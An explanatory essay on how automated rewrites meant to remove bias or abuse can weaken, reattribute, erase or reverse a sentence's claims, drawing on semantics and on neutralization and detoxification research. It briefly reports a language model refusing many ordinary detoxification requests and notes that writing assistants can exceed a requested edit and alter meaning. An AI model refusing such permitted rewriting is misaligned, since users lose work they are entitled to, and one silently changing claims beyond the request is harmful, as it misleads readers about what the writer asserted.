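# When rewriting text to remove bias changes what it asserts

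## What a sentence asserts and how a rewrite can change it

Researchers have built programs that rewrite biased or abusive text automatically. Removing subjective or slanted wording is called neutralization, and rewriting abusive text so that it no longer offends but keeps its meaning is called detoxification. General writing assistants such as ChatGPT can also make a text milder when a user asks only for a cleaner draft. These rewrites are all meant to change how a text is worded while keeping its substance, but they often weaken what the writer asserted, attribute it to somebody else, leave it out, or reverse it.

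A sentence's claim is what it commits its writer to being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes two main accounts of this commitment. On the first, people who assert something are open to blame if it turns out false. On the second, they must answer challenges such as "How do you know that?" or withdraw the assertion. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that commitment alone does not make an assertion, because the speaker must also present the proposition explicitly as true. This leaves room for commitments that writers never spell out, and rewriting programs often change those.

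### One sentence and six rewrites

Take an invented sentence from an imaginary blog:

> The ministry's damn reckless cuts killed 40 patients last winter.

The blogger has committed to quite a lot here. The ministry made cuts, the cuts were reckless, 40 patients died last winter, and the cuts caused those deaths. The blogger is also plainly angry. A program with instructions to make the sentence neutral could produce any of the following:

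1. The ministry's reckless cuts killed 40 patients last winter.
2. The ministry's cuts killed 40 patients last winter.
3. The ministry's cuts contributed to the deaths of 40 patients last winter.
4. Critics say the ministry's cuts contributed to the deaths of 40 patients last winter.
5. The ministry's cuts affected patients last winter.
6. The ministry's cuts did not cause the death of any patient last winter.

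Dropping "damn" mainly changes the tone, which is the attitude a wording conveys beyond what would make the sentence true or false. *Expressive meaning*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, puts words like "ouch" and "oops" in this category because people use them to express a feeling rather than describe one, and they don't affect whether a sentence is true. The linguist Christopher Potts, who built a theory of such expressions, treats their meaning in *The expressive dimension* as fundamentally different from descriptive meaning. So without the swearword, the blogger asserts the same facts and sounds calmer. But before an adjective, "damn" can sound like "very". Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, finds "John is a very bad lawyer" an inadequate paraphrase of "John is a damn bad lawyer", though it is clearly some kind of paraphrase. If the blogger meant that the cuts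 were very reckless, removing "damn" also weakens the claim slightly.

"Reckless" is different, although a program that searches for emotive words might well treat the two alike. Calling the cuts reckless means that the ministry ignored a risk it should have heeded. Without the word, the blogger still holds the cuts responsible for 40 deaths but says nothing about fault. The sentence would still be true if the ministry had cut carefully, on good advice, with no money left. An editor may have good reasons to remove the word, but doing so removes part of what the blogger was prepared to defend.

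Replacing "killed" with "contributed to the deaths of" weakens the causal claim. One sentence entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "The cuts killed 40 patients" entails "the cuts contributed to the deaths of 40 patients", but the second sentence does not entail the first, since a cut in night staffing might play a small part in deaths that were mainly due to influenza. To defend "killed", the blogger needs something like evidence that the patients would have lived without the cuts, which is much more than they need to defend "contributed to".

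Hedges are words or phrases, such as "may" or "arguably", that lower a writer's commitment to a claim. Like a weaker claim, a hedged one leaves the writer with less to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives "I think", "probably" and "perhaps" as examples, and contrasts them with boosters such as "surely" and "absolutely". If the program had written that the cuts "may have killed 40 patients", the accusation would have been just as serious, but the blogger would have been less committed to it. With "contributed to", the blogger asserts a smaller accusation outright.

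The weaker wording can also lead readers to infer an implicature, which is something a writer suggests through the choice of words without asserting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), someone who says that the knave stole most of the tarts ordinarily suggests that he did not steal them all, yet can add "in fact, he stole them all" without contradiction. Similarly, many readers of "contributed to" will suppose that the cuts were not the main cause, because a writer who thought they were would have used a stronger verb. A rewrite can also turn an asserted claim into an implicature. In "Forty patients died after the ministry's cuts", the blogger asserts the order of events and leaves readers to infer the cause. The blogger still suggests that the cuts were to blame, but could add "of unrelated illnesses" without contradiction.

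When the program adds "Critics say", it turns the blogger's own claim into a report of someone else's, which is attribution. The blogger is now responsible for whether the critics exist and said this, but not for whether anybody died. If asked "How do you know that?", the blogger can produce a press release. A reader may well infer that the blogger has no independent grounds for the claim. The Stanford entry on assertion gives a similar example. Someone who answers a question about where John spends the summer with "Somewhere in Canada" suggests that they don't know where in Canada, because a cooperative speaker who knew more would have said more. If the blogger had spent a month reading hospital records, the inference invited by the program's edit would be false.

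"The ministry's cuts affected patients last winter" is true if a few people waited an extra week for an appointment. The original sentence entails this version, just as it entails the one with "contributed to", so the two edits are logically of the same kind, and the difference between weakening a claim and erasing it is one of degree. A fair test is whether the ministry would still want to dispute anything in the rewrite. It would have nothing to dispute in the "affected" version, which omits both the deaths and their number.

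In the last version, the blogger denies the causal link. A reader who trusts the blog will now believe that the blogger sides with the ministry, and the blogger will have to defend a position they attacked in the original sentence.

### Two tests

The first test is whether the original or the rewrite could be true when the other is not.

| Rewrite | Original true, rewrite false? | Rewrite true, original not? |
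|---|---|---|
| "damn" dropped | No | No, unless "damn" meant "very" |
| "reckless" dropped | No | Yes, if the ministry took proper care |
| "contributed to the deaths of" | No | Yes, if the cuts were a minor factor |
| "Critics say" added | Yes, if nobody has said so | Yes, if the critics are wrong |
| "affected patients" | No | Yes, if patients only waited longer |
| Causal link denied | Yes, whenever the original is true | Yes |

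The middle column helps to explain why weakening seems so harmless. If the original was accurate, the versions with "contributed to" and "affected" are accurate too, so checking them against the facts will reveal no error. Only a comparison with the original shows what is missing. Attribution has a "yes" on both sides because the subject has changed from the hospital to what people say about the hospital. Denial also has a "yes" on both sides, but a denial and the original can never both be true, whereas critics can make a claim that is also true.

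The right-hand column covers whether the original is "not true", rather than whether it is false, because philosophers have disagreed about sentences that take something false for granted. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because there is no such king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence is neither true nor false, because it takes for granted a king who does not exist. The same question arises for "the ministry's reckless cuts" if the cuts were prudent. Comparing a rewrite with its source doesn't require settling the dispute, because on both accounts the original is not true, while the version without "reckless" may still be true.

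The second test is to negate the sentence and see what is left:

> The ministry's damn reckless cuts did not kill 40 patients last winter.

The sentence no longer makes the accusation about the deaths, but it still conveys that there were cuts and that they were reckless. This content is a presupposition, which a sentence treats as given and still conveys when negated. Presuppositions are common in ordinary prose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. So does "China has not stopped stockpiling metals". Presuppositions are also awkward to argue with. A ministry spokesman who announces that "our reckless cuts did not kill anyone" denies that the cuts caused deaths but concedes that they were reckless.

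When we judge a rewrite, we should treat a presupposition as part of the claim, because it commits the writer much as an open assertion does. The blogger could hardly write the original sentence and then add "though the cuts were not reckless", and anyone who objected to "reckless" would be entitled to a defence of it. This holds even though, by Marsili's definition, the blogger has not asserted that the cuts were reckless, having never explicitly presented it as true.

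The Stanford entry advises trying other settings besides negation, such as questions, conditionals and reports of what someone believes. Some common edits put the original sentence into these settings. "Did the ministry's reckless cuts kill 40 patients?" withdraws the accusation of killing but keeps the accusation of recklessness. The effect of "Critics say the ministry's reckless cuts killed 40 patients" is less clear. Presuppositions tend to carry through less reliably in reports of other people's beliefs, so some readers will take "reckless" to be the critics' word and others will take it to be the blogger's. An editor who only adds "critics say" may therefore have attributed the killing claim to the critics but not the charge of recklessness.

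Negation is limited as a test because tone survives it too. The negated sentence above still sounds angry. Sauerland (2007) writes in *Beyond Unpluggability* that a speaker who says "that damn bastard John" conveys a low opinion of John wherever the phrase appears in a sentence, however deeply it is embedded in other clauses. Telling "damn" from "reckless" therefore takes both tests, because what each word conveys survives negation, but only the recklessness of the cuts affects whether the sentence is true. "But" is like "damn" in this respect. "The cuts saved money but killed 40 patients" and "The cuts saved money and killed 40 patients" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a program that replaces "but" with "and" removes a sense of contrast without changing the stated facts.

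### "Exposed as" and "described as"

Changing one verb can substantially change what a sentence asserts. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) describes programs trained on Wikipedia sentences from before and after editors neutralized them. In an example on the first page, a program changed a headline about the American senator John McCain from "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician".

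Pryzant and colleagues attribute the difference to "expose" being a factive verb. Factive verbs presuppose that what follows them is true. "Know" is another example, since nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. "Describe" does not presuppose this. On their reading, both headlines convey that someone says McCain is unprincipled, but only the first adds the writer's own opinion that he is. They present the edit as an example of how to neutralize a text.

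Under the truth test, the new headline can be true while the old one is false, because McCain's opponents could have described him as unprincipled and been wrong. Whether the old one can be true while the new one is false is more doubtful. Leaked papers might expose a politician before anybody has described him as anything, though a headline about it would presumably count as a description. The negated sentence "McCain was not exposed as an unprincipled politician" is ambiguous, since it might mean that he kept his lack of principle hidden or that he was not unprincipled. This ambiguity matters little here. The linguist Gerald Gazdar argued that a presupposition is usually also an entailment when nothing such as a negation surrounds the word that triggers it. So the plain headline commits its writer to McCain's being unprincipled, whether we call that a presupposition or an entailment.

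The rewrite keeps the charge word for word, along with the information that someone has made it. It loses the writer's commitment to the charge and the suggestion that something hidden has come to light. It also doesn't attribute that commitment to anyone else in particular. "Critics say" at least points to a group of people, but "described as" leaves readers unable to tell a rival's insult from an ethics committee's finding.

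Whether that counts as an improvement depends on facts outside the sentence. In another pair from the same Wikipedia data, an editor made the same kind of change, from "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "alleging a vast world conspiracy", and few people would want the original back. But in a headline about a man whom a court has just convicted of fraud, "described as a fraudster" is misleading because it treats a settled matter as open. Pryzant and colleagues' programs could not check whether a presupposition was true. At the end of their paper, they write that a more sophisticated system would recognize when one is, and suggest that it would then have no reason to treat the presupposition as subjective.

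Some of the other edits in the paper closely match the hospital rewrites. When a user directed the program to change "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, it wrote "incident", which need not involve any deaths. It changed "assassination" to "killing", a weaker claim that the original entails. In a headline about a stabbing that "proves terrorism is still here", the human editor hedged by changing "proves" to "may prove". The program attempted the same edit but produced "may may terrorism". Models have become far more fluent since 2019, so such edits are now easier to miss.

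### Who rewrites text this way

Wikipedia's volunteers were removing slanted wording by hand, under the site's "neutral point of view" policy, long before there were programs to do it. Their edits supplied the training data for the McCain program.

Moderation tools now rewrite other people's messages as they are sent. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the gaming platform would start rephrasing profanity in players' chat instead of replacing whole messages with hash marks. "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat is notified that the system has rephrased the message. Because a command asserts nothing, this rewrite has no claim to damage. In another example from the announcement, a player swears while trying to warn a friend about a monster. Rephrasing preserves the warning, which the old filter would have hidden behind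 hash marks. Profanity is among the easiest things to rephrase without changing a claim, since swearwords often convey only tone, but Roblox still concedes that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly".

Writing assistants are the third group, and the only one where the user may not have asked for any change of substance. English Wikipedia tightened its rules on them in March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the new guideline, which bars text generated by language models from articles. Editors may still ask a model for small improvements to their own writing if they review the results and the model adds no content of its own. The rule, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), warns that models can go beyond the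 request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

There are four main views about what rewriting of this kind can do and what it should do:

- Bias can be removed while the claim is kept, as Pryzant and colleagues assume when they define the task as producing a sentence with the bias gone and the meaning as similar as possible.
- Some bias is part of the claim, because one of the two kinds that Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, found in Wikipedia edits consists in making a proposition seem more or less certain, and an editor who adjusts the certainty adjusts what the writer is committed to.
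- Less offence is worth some lost content, at least where the alternative is to leave the abuse standing or to block the message altogether.
- Only the writer may change the claim, so a program can suggest "contributed to" in place of "killed" but has no business making the substitution by itself.

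## The view that bias can be removed while the claim is kept

Builders of rewriting programs usually start from the fact that human editors remove bias from text every day. When a Wikipedia editor deletes "magnificent" from "magnificent seventh-round knockout win", the sentence still describes a seventh-round knockout win by the same boxer. When another editor changes "mankind's perceived idea of hell" to "humanity's", the song lyrics being described are still about the same idea. The builders reason that if people can do this for thousands of sentences, a program should be able to learn it from their examples.

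Abusive messages seem to strengthen the case, because swearwords often convey only tone. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, point out that a moderator who detects a harmful message can do little except delete it, and suggest that a program could remove the toxicity and keep the useful content. The people they paid to rewrite toxic sentences made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, counting each deletion, insertion or rewording of neighbouring words as one change. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, used GPT-4 to describe how people had cleaned up sentences in nine languages, and concluded that small local edits are generally enough. Spanish annotators mostly deleted the toxic phrases and Chinese annotators mostly rephrased them, but annotators did not often add anything new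 in any of the languages.

The builders do not claim that this works for every sentence. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) claim it only for rude messages whose point is inoffensive, and accept that a message with a toxic point can hardly be made polite without changing that point. So the view is that a small edit will remove the slant or abuse from a large class of sentences and leave what they assert more or less unchanged. How convincing this is depends on how large the class is and whether a program can find the right edit.

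### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

The Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC) is the collection of before-and-after sentences that trained the McCain program. To build it, Pryzant and colleagues began with 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor had given a reason related to the "neutral point of view" (NPOV) policy. They then dropped any revision that:

- changed more than one sentence, or more than half of the words;
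- changed fewer than four characters;
- mostly involved proper nouns;
- corrected spelling or grammar;
- added a reference or a link;
- altered tables, punctuation or other non-literary elements.

They matched each remaining old sentence with the new one that shared the most wording, which produced 181,496 pairs. They also kept 385,639 neighbouring sentences that the editor had left unchanged, as samples of neutral prose.

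These filters favour the view a little. They exclude edits in which someone neutralized a sentence by looking up the facts and adding a source, so a program trained on the corpus gets only the changes of wording, without the evidence behind them. The filters also select for small edits, but a small edit can still change the claim, as the one-word change from "revealing" a conspiracy to "alleging" one does.

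Pryzant and colleagues labelled a random sample of 500 pairs by hand to see what kinds of bias the editors had removed. Framing bias, the use of loaded or one-sided words, accounted for 57.7%. Epistemological bias, wording that makes a claim seem more or less certain than it should, accounted for 25.0%. Demographic bias, such as writing "his career" about programmers in general, accounted for 11.7%, and the remaining 5.6% was noise.

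Framing accounts for more than half of the bias the editors removed, and only some of it is tone. In one of the paper's examples, an editor changed a description of a video game's gameplay from "pilfered from" another game to "based on" it, which removed an accusation of theft. In another framing example, "the deepest game in the world" became "one of the deepest", which is a weaker claim. Demographic edits fit the view better on the whole, because "humanity" and "mankind" refer to the same people. Epistemological edits fit it worst, because they adjust how certain a claim is.

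### How the two programs edit a sentence

Pryzant and colleagues trained two programs on 53,803 pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word, and kept 1,000 others for testing. Single-word edits make up less than a third of the corpus, and the researchers think they probably involve some of the simplest cases of bias.

Their "modular" program consists of a detector and a rewriter. The detector estimates the probability that each word is biased. It uses BERT, an early language model that represents a word as a list of numbers reflecting its context, and earlier researchers' lists of words such as hedges and factive verbs. It also considers the article's topic, because editors make neutrality edits more often in history and politics than in meteorology. During training, the correct answer for a word was 1 if the Wikipedia editor had changed or deleted it and 0 if not.

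The rewriter has its own list of numbers, h, for each word in the sentence. Before it writes anything, the program adjusts these lists using the detector's probabilities:

> h′ = h + p · v

Here v is another list of numbers, the same for every word. Suppose the detector gives "pilfered" a probability of 0.9 and "gameplay" a probability of 0.01. The program then adds nine-tenths of v to the numbers for "pilfered" and only a hundredth of v to the numbers for "gameplay". The program learns v along with everything else, and adding it ends up marking which words to reword and which are safe to copy. The rewriter then produces the new sentence one word at a time, either copying a word from the original or choosing one from its vocabulary.

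The rewriter was first trained on the neutral sentences, reconstructing each one from a version with the words slightly shuffled and about a quarter of them missing. It was then trained jointly with the detector on the pairs of biased and neutral sentences. In this second stage, mistakes on words that the Wikipedia editor had introduced counted 1.3 times as much as other mistakes, because otherwise a program can do fairly well by copying the whole sentence. Because the rewrite depends on p, a user can also overrule the detector and mark a word by hand, which is how "massacre" became "incident".

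The "concurrent" program finds and removes bias in one step, without a separate detector. BERT reads the sentence, and a similar rewriter works directly from the numbers BERT produces. This makes the program easier to train, but users cannot see which words it treats as biased or make it target different ones.

Both programs rely on copying most of the words to preserve meaning. Neither has a component that represents what the sentence asserts or tests whether the new version could be true when the old one is false. Copying works well when the changed word conveys only tone, but it doesn't keep the claim the same when that word is part of what the sentence asserts.

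The detector was good at imitating Wikipedia's editors. In 75.9% of test sentences, the word it gave the highest probability of being biased was the one the editor had changed. Crowdworkers given the same task picked that word only 54.3% of the time. The program was also somewhat sensitive to context. It left "dominant" alone in a description of a boxer's performance but deleted it from a sentence about Jewish history and "other dominant peoples", as the editors had done.

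### What the human raters found

To judge the rewrites, Pryzant and colleagues recruited crowdworkers who had passed a test of spotting bias. The workers compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in bias from −2 to 2, with negative numbers meaning the rewrite was less biased, and the difference in meaning from 0 ("identical") to 4 ("totally different").

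| Who or what made the edit | Bias | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only deletes the detected word | −0.324 | 1.108 |
| Concurrent program | −0.423 | 0.758 |
| Modular program | −0.467 | 0.996 |
| Wikipedia's editors | −0.551 | 1.128 |

The editors removed the most bias, and the raters also thought the editors had changed the meaning most. This is a problem for the view, because the programs are meant to copy the editors' work. It suggests that experienced editors do not treat a sentence's meaning as fixed when they neutralize it, and that a program could come closer to their standard by changing the meaning more.

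However, the ratings do not show that removing bias always changes the meaning. The program that only deleted words changed the meaning about as much as the editors did and removed much less bias, so a clumsy edit can do badly on both. The ratings also do not show that the editors changed what the sentences claimed, because the raters scored "meaning" as a whole, and someone who felt that a sentence had lost its warmth could reasonably have marked it as different. The raters also agreed least about meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.33 for meaning, 0.51 for bias and 0.65 for fluency.

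An average score of 1 could mean that every rewrite changed the meaning slightly, or that a quarter changed it completely and the rest not at all. A program can also get a low score for changing meaning by leaving sentences as they were. When the researchers examined 50 of their programs' errors, 38% were sentences that the program had left unchanged. If the raters saw many such sentences from the concurrent program, those sentences account for part of its advantage over the editors.

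In another 42% of the errors, the program edited the sentence differently from the Wikipedia editor. The researchers judged that four-fifths of these edits were still valid ways to neutralize the sentence, which supports the view, since there is often more than one acceptable neutral wording. In one of the others, an editor had changed a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to his "use" of it, which at least still says what he did with the labor. The program wrote "his actions of leased labor", which no longer says what he did with it.

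The programs also edited writing from outside Wikipedia: partisan books and magazines, slanted headlines and Donald Trump's campaign speeches. The modular program reduced bias by about half a point in all three. The concurrent program changed meaning less each time, but in the books and the speeches its effect on bias was too small to distinguish from zero. The approach is at its best in a headline beginning "Zuckerberg claims Facebook can", where the concurrent program replaced "claims" with "says". This removes a hint of doubt and still reports the same statement by the same person. The program also changed "Activists have filed a lawsuit" to "Critics have filed a lawsuit". That edit may change the claim, because activists and critics may be different people, and nothing in the sentence shows that these activists had criticized anyone before they sued.

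### Four ways to take out abuse

Researchers who remove abuse rather than slant have mostly used one of four designs, which put the claim at risk in different ways.

The oldest method is deletion, in which a program compares each message with a list of offensive words and removes the matches. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) assembled lists for 15 languages, with 133 entries for Hindi and 141,000 for Russian. Deletion works when the swearword is only there for emphasis. When Logacheva and colleagues applied it to "your types of examples are idiotic", it produced "your types of examples are", which removed the sentence's only claim about the examples along with the insult. Swearwords are also only part of the problem. Edits to the most common ones made up about 28% of the changes that paid workers made to sentences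 from Reddit, 22% for Twitter, and only 3% for Jigsaw, another collection of toxic comments.

Mask-and-refill programs blank out suspicious words and have a language model fill the gaps. The MaRCo program, which Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) present in *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, finds those words by comparing two versions of BART, a small language model that had learned to repair damaged text. One version, the "expert", had further training on a million non-toxic comments, and the other, the "anti-expert", on 100,000 toxic ones. MaRCo hides each word of a sentence in turn and has both versions predict what belongs in the gap. It then measures how far apart the predictions are:

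> d = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert give to every word in the vocabulary, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the two agree exactly, d is zero. If d is well above the average for the sentence, the program masks the word. To write the new sentence, it scores each possible next word by combining three numbers:

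> score = z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻

The first score, z, comes from an unmodified BART that takes the original sentence as input and tends to repeat it. The program adds the expert's score z⁺, weighted by α₁, and subtracts the anti-expert's score z⁻, weighted by α₂. A masked word that turns out to be harmless will therefore usually reappear.

In the researchers' demonstration, "Just talk like a white person" becomes "Just talk like a good person". The rewrite removes the racial stereotype, but it also removes the advice, since the speaker was recommending a way of talking and the new sentence recommends nothing in particular. Hallinan and colleagues would count this as a success, because they set out to preserve only the non-toxic meaning. They also admit that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to disentangle. The typical danger with refilling is that the program has to put something in the gap.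 CondBERT, an older program of this type, masked "idiotic" in the sentence about examples and replaced it with "very interesting", which turned a criticism into a compliment.

The third design is to train a model on pairs of toxic and polite sentences, as neutralization programs learn from the WNC. Since nobody edits abuse into politeness on a large scale, Logacheva and colleagues had to pay people to create the pairs. They set up three tasks on a crowdsourcing website:

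1. Workers rewrote a toxic sentence so that it no longer sounded offensive but kept its meaning. They could also decline and choose a reason, one of which was "Removing the offense will change the meaning".
2. Workers looked at the original and the rewrite and judged whether the two meant the same.
3. Workers checked the rewrite for insults and swearwords.

The researchers paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a refusal only if someone else had also refused. They put 21,000 sentences through these steps and obtained at least one acceptable rewrite for 12,610 of them. To help ensure that the claim was kept, people compared the meanings before any rewrite entered the collection.

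It also worked much better than the alternatives at the time. Six language researchers judged whether rewrites of 200 test sentences kept the content. BART trained on the new pairs kept it 92.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for deletion and 25.0% for CondBERT. For the sentence about examples, BART wrote "your types of examples are not good". This is probably the best single result from before 2025 in support of the view, but the test excluded sentences that no one had managed to clean up.

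A model trained on pairs will also pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. "Not good" is a milder verdict than "idiotic", and polite people naturally soften their words in this way. Some of the workers even replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, apparently because they thought any sensitive topic was inappropriate. A model that learned to do the same could make a report of a killing vaguer even if the report contained nothing rude.

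Other teams have since used the method in more languages. For *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues translated the task instructions, had native speakers correct them, and collected rewrites of about 8,500 sentences in Russian, 2,100 in Ukrainian and 337 in Spanish. Collections in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese followed. For the 2025 competition, language specialists added 600 pairs in each of Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The organizers told the specialists to rephrase toxic words and delete them only as a last resort.

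One native speaker with a doctorate in computational linguistics wrote all 600 rewrites in the French pairs, and the team then used a language model to score them for content. The model rated 3.3% as losing some content, and most of the others as changing only in tone or becoming less emotionally intense. But another model had already screened out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, and no human repeated the scoring. The result supports the view that a careful person can remove bias and keep the claim, but only for sentences that already seemed possible to detoxify.

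The last of the four designs is to prompt a large language model, which needs no special training. *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to remove or replace all toxic content while preserving the original meaning, viewpoint and emotional tone. But the prompt's list of toxic content includes "politically sensitive material" and threats as well as insults. A model cannot remove politically sensitive material from a political complaint and also preserve the viewpoint, so it can follow only one half of the instruction.

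A longer version of the prompt includes sample rewrites for the model to imitate. In a mild one, "they can do all the crazy shit they like" becomes "They can do all they want", which drops the opinion that what they do is crazy. Another turns a complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to unrepentant rapists than to married gay people into "The church is full of unrighteous people". This removes the specific accusation, and a model that follows the example will remove such accusations too.

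Prompted models can also refuse to rewrite a sentence. Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, refused 278 of 671 test sentences when given no examples to follow, and still refused 213 when given some. Yu and colleagues add that models that comply often restructure the whole sentence, which puts far more of the content at risk than changing a word or two.

### What builders use in 2025 and 2026

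Deletion and the early refilling programs have fallen out of use, except that competition organizers still use deletion as a baseline. Dementieva and colleagues list the entries in the 2025 competition, almost all of which relied on larger language models. One team used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to work through each sentence step by step. Another gave GPT-4o-mini a fixed instruction and three examples in the right language. Several used mT0, a multilingual model that had done well the year before.

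Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, describe one of the leading entries, which combined prompting with training on pairs. They started with Google's open model Gemma 3 and trained an added component, about half a percent of the model's size, on roughly 18,000 pairs, many of them produced by machine translation. Their prompt tells the model to identify the toxic elements, work out what the sentence means, rewrite it in neutral words, and check that the result is not toxic. It does not tell the model to check that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. The program also wrote three versions of each sentence and chose the one with the best score, which it calculated partly by comparison with a human rewrite. A moderation tool would have no human rewrite of a new message to use for this comparison. Dang and D'Elia warn that heavy-handed detoxification could strip a message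 of its core purpose, and that the people it silences might include those voicing dissent.

Yu and colleagues tried to get round the shortage of good pairs with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward for good results. They first trained small open models on a fifth of the English pairs, leaving out any whose two halves were too dissimilar. The model then wrote four versions of each toxic sentence and received a reward for each:

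> reward = λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original)

The number λ sets how much politeness counts relative to similarity. Training makes the model more likely to produce versions that score above the average of the four. Of these designs, this one is closest to a direct statement of the view, because it rewards the model for both removing the abuse and keeping the meaning. But the model learns to keep only what the similarity score measures. If that score rated "not good" and "very interesting" as equally close to "idiotic", training would reward both.

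*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites the 2025 competition as evidence that automatic rewriting is still far from the human standard, especially in languages with little training data. It notes that the systems did worst in Tatar.

Developers of neutralization models have begun to give them Wikipedia's rules as well as its edits. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) used a language model to break the NPOV policy into more than a hundred rules, each with a condition and an action. DeepSeek-V4 identifies which conditions apply to a sentence, then rewrites it using only the matching actions. The researchers tested this on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had disputed. Another model scored the results, and two people checked a sample of 40.

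Without any rules, DeepSeek-V4 fixed the neutrality problem in 32.7% of the sentences and scored 4.70 out of 5 for preserving the content. With the matching rules, it fixed 68.2%, but its preservation score fell to 4.13. A smaller model, Qwen3, went from 6.5% to 64.5%, while its preservation score fell from 4.94 to 3.70. As with Wikipedia's editors and the concurrent program in 2019, the version that kept more of the content left most of the bias in place, even though these models are far more capable.

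Removing more bias does not always mean preserving less of the claim. When Sun and colleagues instead gave DeepSeek-V4 passages from the policy that resembled the sentence, increasing the number of passages from five to 20 raised the share of problems fixed from 55.1% to 60.8%. Preservation also rose slightly, so better information can evidently help with both. But some of the loss may come from the policy itself. In the researchers' main example, a sentence calls Hamas a "militant organization", and the rule that applies concerns attributing disputed descriptions to whoever makes them. A model that follows this rule properly will change what the writer asserts, because the writer then reports the description instead of asserting it.

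A simpler precaution is to tell the model to change as little as possible. *WETBench* (2025) and *TSM-Bench* (2026), which test whether software can recognize machine-written text on Wikipedia, do this in their prompts for neutralizing passages. The fuller prompt in *WETBench* also includes two principles from the NPOV policy, "Avoid stating opinions as facts" and "Avoid stating facts as opinions". To follow both, a model has to distinguish facts from opinions, but the prompt gives it only the passage to judge from. For example, a model could not determine from the McCain headline alone whether to write "exposed" or "described".

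## The view that some bias is part of the claim

People who think that some bias is part of the claim argue that slant often lies in what a writer asserts, or in how firmly. In those cases, an editor can remove the slant only by changing the assertion. They therefore see choices like the one between "exposed" and "described" as a difficulty with the task itself, which a better program would not remove.

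### What Wikipedia's editors object to

The linguistic evidence comes mainly from a 2013 study by Recasens and colleagues of 7,464 Wikipedia articles with a past or present neutrality dispute. They extracted short edits whose editors had mentioned point of view in the edit comment, and sorted a sample of 100 by the kind of wording changed.

| Type of wording | Share of sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
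| Factive verbs | 3% | research "revealed" an effect of meditation | research "indicated" it |
| Entailments, including implicative verbs | 25% | "murdered three policemen" | "killed three policemen" |
| Assertive verbs | 11% | "claimed" | "stated" |
| Hedges | 4% | "will decrease" medical innovation | "may have a lower rate" of it |
| Subjective intensifiers | 19% | "fantastic reproductions" | "accurate reproductions" |
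| One-sided terms | 38% | "liberated" eastern Jerusalem | "captured" it |

The first four rows are epistemological bias, which made up 43% of the sample, and the last two are framing bias.

"Revealed" is factive, like "exposed" in the McCain headline, so a writer who uses it asserts that the effect is real, while one who uses "indicated" reports a result that may turn out to be wrong.

Entailments are the largest epistemological group in the table, and editing them changes the claim most plainly. The table's example changes "murdered" to "killed" in a sentence about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. Murder is unlawful, premeditated killing, but Kelly maintained that he had fired in self-defence, and "killed" leaves that possibility open. The group also includes implicative verbs such as "managed to" and "failed to", which entail that the action that follows did or did not happen. In one of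 the study's examples, an engineer "was coerced into accepting" a plea bargain, which entails that the engineer accepted it unwillingly. The editor changed this to "accepted", which is still true if the engineer was coerced, but most readers will now assume a free choice.

Assertive verbs introduce a statement without presupposing that it is true. "Say" and "state" are usually neutral, while "claim" suggests doubt. This row gives the least support to the view, because a person who "claimed" something and a person who "stated" it may have used the same words. Recasens and colleagues also list "point out" among the verbs that cast doubt, which seems wrong, since a writer who uses it normally agrees with the statement it introduces. Their own examples fit this reading better. One editor changed "pointed out" to "said" in a sentence about some conspiracy theorists, while another inserted "points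 out" before the statement that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice.

The slavery edit makes the writer's commitment stronger, as does an edit that deleted "possibly" from a sentence about rural areas having a "possibly higher standard of living". An editor can therefore remove this kind of bias by adding certainty as well as by taking it away. Recasens and colleagues explain that a factive verb is unbiased when reliable sources uncontroversially accept what follows it, and biased when only one side does. Because the same verb can be either, a list of suspicious words could not separate the two cases.

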